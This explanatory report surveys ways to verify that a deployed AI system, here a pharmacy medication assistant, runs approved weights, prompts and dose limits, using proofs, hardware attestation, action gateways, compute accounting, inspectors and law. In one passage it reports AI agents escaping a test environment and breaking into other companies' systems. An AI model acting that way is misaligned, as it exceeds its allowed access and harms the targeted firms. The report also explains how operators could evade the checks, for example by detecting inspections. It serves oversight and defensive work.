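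Even a perfect test would leave the cause unknown, because Camargo showed that an operator can adjust one model's token scores until it answers exactly as another model would. A valid TOPLOC fingerprint doesn't rule this out, because the adjustment happens after the last layer, when the activations already exist. FlashProve's statement does rule it out, because it requires each token to be the one the committed model itself scored highest.

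### Prompts, filters and routing

FlashProve's proof covers the weights and the calculation, but the pharmacy's dose limit may be in the prompt or in a guardrail. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has suggested a rule for a future agreement between governments. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers would have to commit to the software around a model and everything else used when it runs, and lodge the commitments with an independent body. A proof would have to refer to these commitments, or an operator could lodge one prompt and run another.

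The check is easier when the system prompt is public, because the patient's app can then assemble the text $x$ in the statement, which includes the system prompt, from the published prompt and the patient's question. If the operator used a different prompt and this changed the answer, no valid proof would exist for that answer. Such a check would have settled whether xAI was running the Grok prompt it had copied to GitHub, if the model ran in whole-number arithmetic and the prompt was short enough to fit.

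For a private prompt $p$, the operator could publish a salted hash that the regulator has signed after reading the prompt, and the statement would grow. The operator would prove that it knows weights $W$, a prompt $p$, random numbers $r$ and a salt $s$ for which

$$c_W = \text{Commit}(W, r), \qquad c_p = H(s \,\|\, p), \qquad y = \text{Model}_W(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $q$ is the patient's question and $y$ is the whole answer. The patient would learn that the model read the approved prompt without learning what it says. FlashProve doesn't offer this, because its checker has to know the full input. The extra work would be to prove the hash calculation, which is small next to the model's own. Models read tokens instead of letters, so the regulator should sign a hash of the prompt's token list, or the proof would also have to cover the conversion.

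The statement could also include the dose limit, by requiring that the dose in $y$ is at most 40 or that $y$ carries a pharmacist's signature. Comparing two numbers adds almost no computation to the proof, provided that the assistant writes the daily dose in a fixed field. The chain couldn't change the 40 to 60, because the patient's app would check the proof against a statement that contains 40. A filter that is itself a language model requires much more computation, since the operator has to prove that model's calculation as well, with its own commitment and length limit.

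Routing needs the least new work. The app accepts proofs only for the approved commitment $c_W$, so if the chain sends a question to a cheaper model, it has no proof the app will accept. If the approved system uses several models, the app can accept any of their commitments, but the chain could then choose the most lenient model for each question unless the statement being proved includes the routing rule.

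## Does a valid proof cover the whole deployment, and who checks it?

A report describes only the machine that produced it. Suppose the pharmacy chain owns 50 servers and runs the approved program, with the original limit of 40 milligrams, on one of them, using hardware that nobody has opened. The regulator sends that server a nonce and gets back a genuine report with the right measurement. The chain could still be running the program with a limit of 60 milligrams on the other 49, because it decides which servers the regulator sees. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap, since the chain could prove the answers it gives to inspectors and send everyone else answers without proofs.

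Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only then. The first good evidence came from researchers who measured exhaust on ordinary roads.

A patient whose app refuses unattested servers doesn't need to worry about the other 49, because the app checks the machine that is about to answer. But this protects only that patient's questions, and the chain could still send people using its website, phone line or in-store kiosks to the altered servers.

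Sometimes the person at risk is someone other than the user. People who want an AI system without its safeguards won't refuse an unattested server, and neither will the operator's own staff. A regulator worried about misuse therefore needs to know that nobody is getting the model under other rules. Checking any number of compliant servers can't prove this, though finding a single noncompliant one would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

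The regulator could try comparing the number of answers the attested program signed with the number of questions the chain handled. The program can number the answers it signs. If it signed 7,000 on a day when the chain handled 10,000 questions, something else answered the other 3,000. But the chain would have an incentive to understate its total, so the regulator would need an independent count, perhaps from the companies that carry the chain's phone calls and web traffic.

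### Weights that open only on approved machines

The other 49 servers would matter less if they couldn't run the model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard under which a model's builder signs the conditions for decrypting its weights. A key broker then gives the decryption key only to servers whose attestation meets those conditions. The builder can require attestation of the GPU too, and can withdraw access later, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

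The broker's records would help show whether the proof covers the whole deployment. If only the supplier has ever held the unencrypted weights, every server able to run the model must have received a key. The regulator could then ask about every server in those records, not just the one the chain chose to show. This assumes that the approved software never passes the weights on and that no one can extract secrets from the hardware.

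It also assumes that the chain doesn't switch to a free open-weight model, which needs no key. The standard serves the builder's interests, and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". A supplier that earns money from every question has little reason to withhold a key over a dose limit, so the regulator would also have to sign the conditions.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Outsiders can't confirm that from the public demonstration, which runs the broker and the model's server as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates, and none of them covers the GPU's cryptographic evidence.

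### Refusing to act without evidence

The chain can run any program on its own servers, but it depends on other organisations to act on the results. An insurer could refuse to pay for more than 40 milligrams a day of the painkiller unless the claim carried a pharmacist's signature for that order. This check would apply whichever of the 50 servers had advised the patient.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) develops a general design of this kind and uses prescribing as an example. In that example, an AI agent can plan freely but can't issue a prescription for a controlled drug by itself.

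1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central service, the hub, gives it a random identifier for that one action.
2. The agent collects signed statements from three independent services, which hold the patient's records, check for drug interactions and confirm the prescriber's licence. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and refuses if any statement is missing.
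4. The hub applies a fixed rule. For example, the patient must be at least 18 and the licence must cover that class of drug. It then carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it, and logs the decision.

The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. But a service can sign something false, and a licence can be revoked between the check and the prescription. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that collecting so many statements may involve too much overhead for routine actions. A working proof of concept exists, but that overhead has not been measured.

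The design covers only actions that somebody has decided to control, and it works better for actions than for advice. For example, if the assistant approves 50 milligrams and the patient already has the tablets at home, the patient can take them without anyone's permission.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) applies a similar idea inside one organisation's system. A planning program proposes each action, and a *gateway* allows or refuses it. Only one component, the *effector*, holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything. Before making a change, the effector must send a description of it to a *recorder* and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If no other credentials work, and nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key, every change has an earlier entry in the record. Whether the record is complete therefore depends on who holds the credentials.

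Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the chance that a record passes every check and still hides a violation:

$$\Pr[\text{hidden violation}] \le \text{negl} + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The first term is the negligible chance of forging a signature or breaking a hash. The others are the chances that a change went unrecorded, that a program used an input it hadn't declared, and that the recorder's clock was wrong. A leaked password raises $\epsilon_{\text{tc}}$, and cryptography cannot lower it.

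In tests on one machine, the checks accepted every honest record and rejected every attempt to bypass the gateway or tamper with a record, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang say the tests confirm that the mechanism works but do not prove that it is secure. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per task, an overhead of 66% for the smallest task and 4.4% for a batch of 50 run in parallel.

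Their attacker is a hijacked planner, but the pharmacy chain would run the gateway and the recorder and issue the credentials, so it could give a second program a separate password. To prevent this, an outside body would have to issue the credentials. For example, a national prescription service could accept orders only from a key held by the attested guardrail.

### Accounting for every chip

None of this excludes the possibility of a computer that nobody has mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking *declared* work from searching for *undeclared* work. To rule out undeclared work, a checker has to account for the use of every known data centre and establish that there are no hidden ones.

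For the known data centres, researchers propose *compute accounting*. The checker estimates the most computing the chips could have done in some period, $C_{\max}$, and subtracts each declared job $C_i$ that it has verified, for instance by rerunning parts of it:

$$U = C_{\max} - \sum_i C_i$$

If the remainder $U$ is too small for a forbidden training run, it can't contain one. But the sum can be misleading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that officially needed $10^{25}$ operations but used $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An honest operator would then have to explain the extra $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a dishonest one could claim that secret work was repeated calculations.

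*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's cables instead. The checker hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves, then later asks the operator to show that the declared work corresponds to that traffic. If an undeclared program sent an answer, the hashes would include it, but no declared work would account for it. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't detect computers elsewhere.

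These methods are a poor fit for the pharmacy. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for thousands of chips running for months, whereas changing 40 to 60 takes no extra computing. Even a secret second assistant would need very little. Going by FlashProve's figures, a model like Llama 4 Maverick could read a day's 10,000 questions in about 20 minutes of GPU time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, does not cover consumer graphics cards, and a small medical model could run on one.

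### Inspectors and insiders

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The scheme's designers call the highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

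An inspector who tests the service from outside has to look like a customer, or the operator can enforce the rules only during the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) helps by letting the Commission make the provider of a general-purpose AI model disable any logging that could track the Commission's access. The provider might still recognise the account or guess from the questions that it is being tested.

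Insiders don't need to guess which server is the real one. An engineer has to change the limit, and the chain's pharmacists would notice that patients asking about 50 milligrams no longer reached them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Few insiders are in a position to report a change that one person makes alone at 3 a.m., like the Grok edit of May 2025.

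### Who does the checking

Software on the user's device is the only checker that can look at every request, and it uses almost no computing power. But the pharmacy chain writes its own app, so it could let patients' questions through after a failed check. Patients would be better protected if the regulator published the checking code and examined the app to confirm that it used that code. Web browsers worked as a check on certificate authorities partly because other companies made the browsers and risked losing their own users.

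An app can only compare hashes, so someone has to read what was hashed. Operators usually pay for audits, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The EU has rules meant to address this for experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert whose independence is in doubt. Few people can audit a large AI system, and many of them have worked for AI companies, so the 12-month rule may exclude a lot of them.

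Volunteers don't have that conflict of interest, but they can't make anyone act, as NEAR AI's reviewers discovered. They also choose work that interests them, so a rule like a pharmacy's dose limit may go unchecked.

Public bodies have the legal power to check AI systems but have struggled to use it. The Next Web reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI models, and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. When an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". JURIST reports that the Commission has since enlarged its enforcement team.

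The most persistent checkers are probably those with something to lose. Google found Symantec's false certificates because they were for Google's own website. For the medication assistant, the insurer that pays for overdoses has a similar motive, and so does a rival chain that still pays for its pharmacists' sign-offs. The rival would be good at spotting cheating but shouldn't be allowed to read its competitor's code, so the regulator would have to read it.

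### What the law requires

No jurisdiction seems to require hardware attestation for AI services yet. But several laws let regulators ask about changes, and an EU regulator could probably demand attestation evidence.

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including source code. Providers that don't comply face fines. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, so the Commission could presumably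 ask for attestation reports from every server. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

These powers let the Commission gather evidence when it carries out an evaluation, but they don't give patients anything to check. They cover general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, whereas national authorities would normally supervise the pharmacy's assistant.

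If the assistant counts as a high-risk system, its provider will have to have it reassessed after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Raising the limit to 60 would probably qualify, but the provider has to notice and report its own change. The duty also doesn't apply yet. An EU regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

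The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks could open that month. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Act. If they are right, operators may also be able to describe a trial of looser rules as research.

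American rules rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Promptfoo's *How AI Regulation Changed in 2025* reports that federal agencies buying language models must request model cards, evaluation results and acceptable use policies.

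The most relevant American text is a procurement clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) summarises the June 2026 draft, which would have required contractors to give at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes and to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. The draft also mentions "attestation", but only in the sense of a supplier's statement that it has met the requirements. The GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners whose changes to a model might covertly affect its outputs. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the GSA issued a version in October, ahead of formal rulemaking, that incorporated some of the public comments. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific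 acquisition rules* (2026) gives 19 October as its starting date. The terms in force may differ from the June draft.

### Agreements between laboratories or states

Two AI companies might each agree to run a certain safeguard if the other does too. Each has engineers who could read the other's code and a strong motive to catch cheating, but neither will hand its code to a competitor. A program they both accept, running in a TEE, could check both systems and report only whether they comply, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design for audits. Baker and colleagues suggest using companies' voluntary commitments as pilot projects.

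States have a harder problem, because a government that expects cheating won't trust attestation signed by its rival's chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence that don't depend much on one another:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that both sides have examined, which intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard the chips are working
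- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. States could probably get round the chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress, but the methods that rely on people need little preparation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on the narrower problem of checking, through video inspections and timed replies, that exported chips stay where the buyer said they would be. These methods only detect violations, so enforcement falls to governments.

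Most of these proposals concern large training runs or the release of a dangerous model. Editing a single line of a guardrail could break an agreement on how a deployed model must behave, and power meters wouldn't detect the change. To verify that kind of agreement, states would need the taps or the chips to show which software was running.

### Objections to compulsory attestation

The obvious objection is cost, which depends on the method. Schnabl and colleagues' CPU-only prototype and proofs like FlashProve's both cost many times as much as ordinary GPU inference. TEEs that include the GPU are much cheaper, and MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that confidential virtual machines run ordinary software, whereas early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. The pharmacy could also attest only the guardrail and the dispensing rules.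 Paying people to review each release would cost more, and no hardware reduces that expense.

Older equipment is harder to verify. DigiCert, which sells security products, describes medical devices that American regulators cleared in a fixed configuration years ago. Hospitals can't take them offline, and some have no TPM. DigiCert proposes adding evidence around the cleared software without altering it, but a device without a security chip can't sign that evidence in a trustworthy way. A law could reasonably exempt such devices until their owners replace them.

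Companies also worry about exposing their trade secrets. Salted hashes and checks inside a TEE address much of this concern, and the Commission's experts must protect what they see. But someone eventually has to read the prompt, and a regulator that holds every AI company's secrets is an attractive target. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

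If a law required hardware evidence, nearly everyone would have to buy from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or a cloud company with its own chips. Those companies could raise prices, and their governments could cut off foreign customers. The law could instead specify what the evidence must show and accept either a report from any suitable chip or a cryptographic proof. That would help smaller chip makers, but proofs are still too slow and limited for most services, so buyers would still have few options for some years.

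The objection about urgent fixes is the strongest. If an operator discovered its assistant approving a lethal combination of drugs during a 30-day notice period or a waiting period before release, it would have to leave the assistant running or shut it down. The parties could agree on an emergency route for changes that make the rules stricter. Software can confirm that a new dose limit is lower than the old one, so such a change could take effect at once, with an entry in the public log, and lapse after three days unless the other parties signed it. Software can't tell whether a rewritten prompt or a retrained model is stricter, so a person would have to approve those changes, and the parties would need someone on call at all hours.
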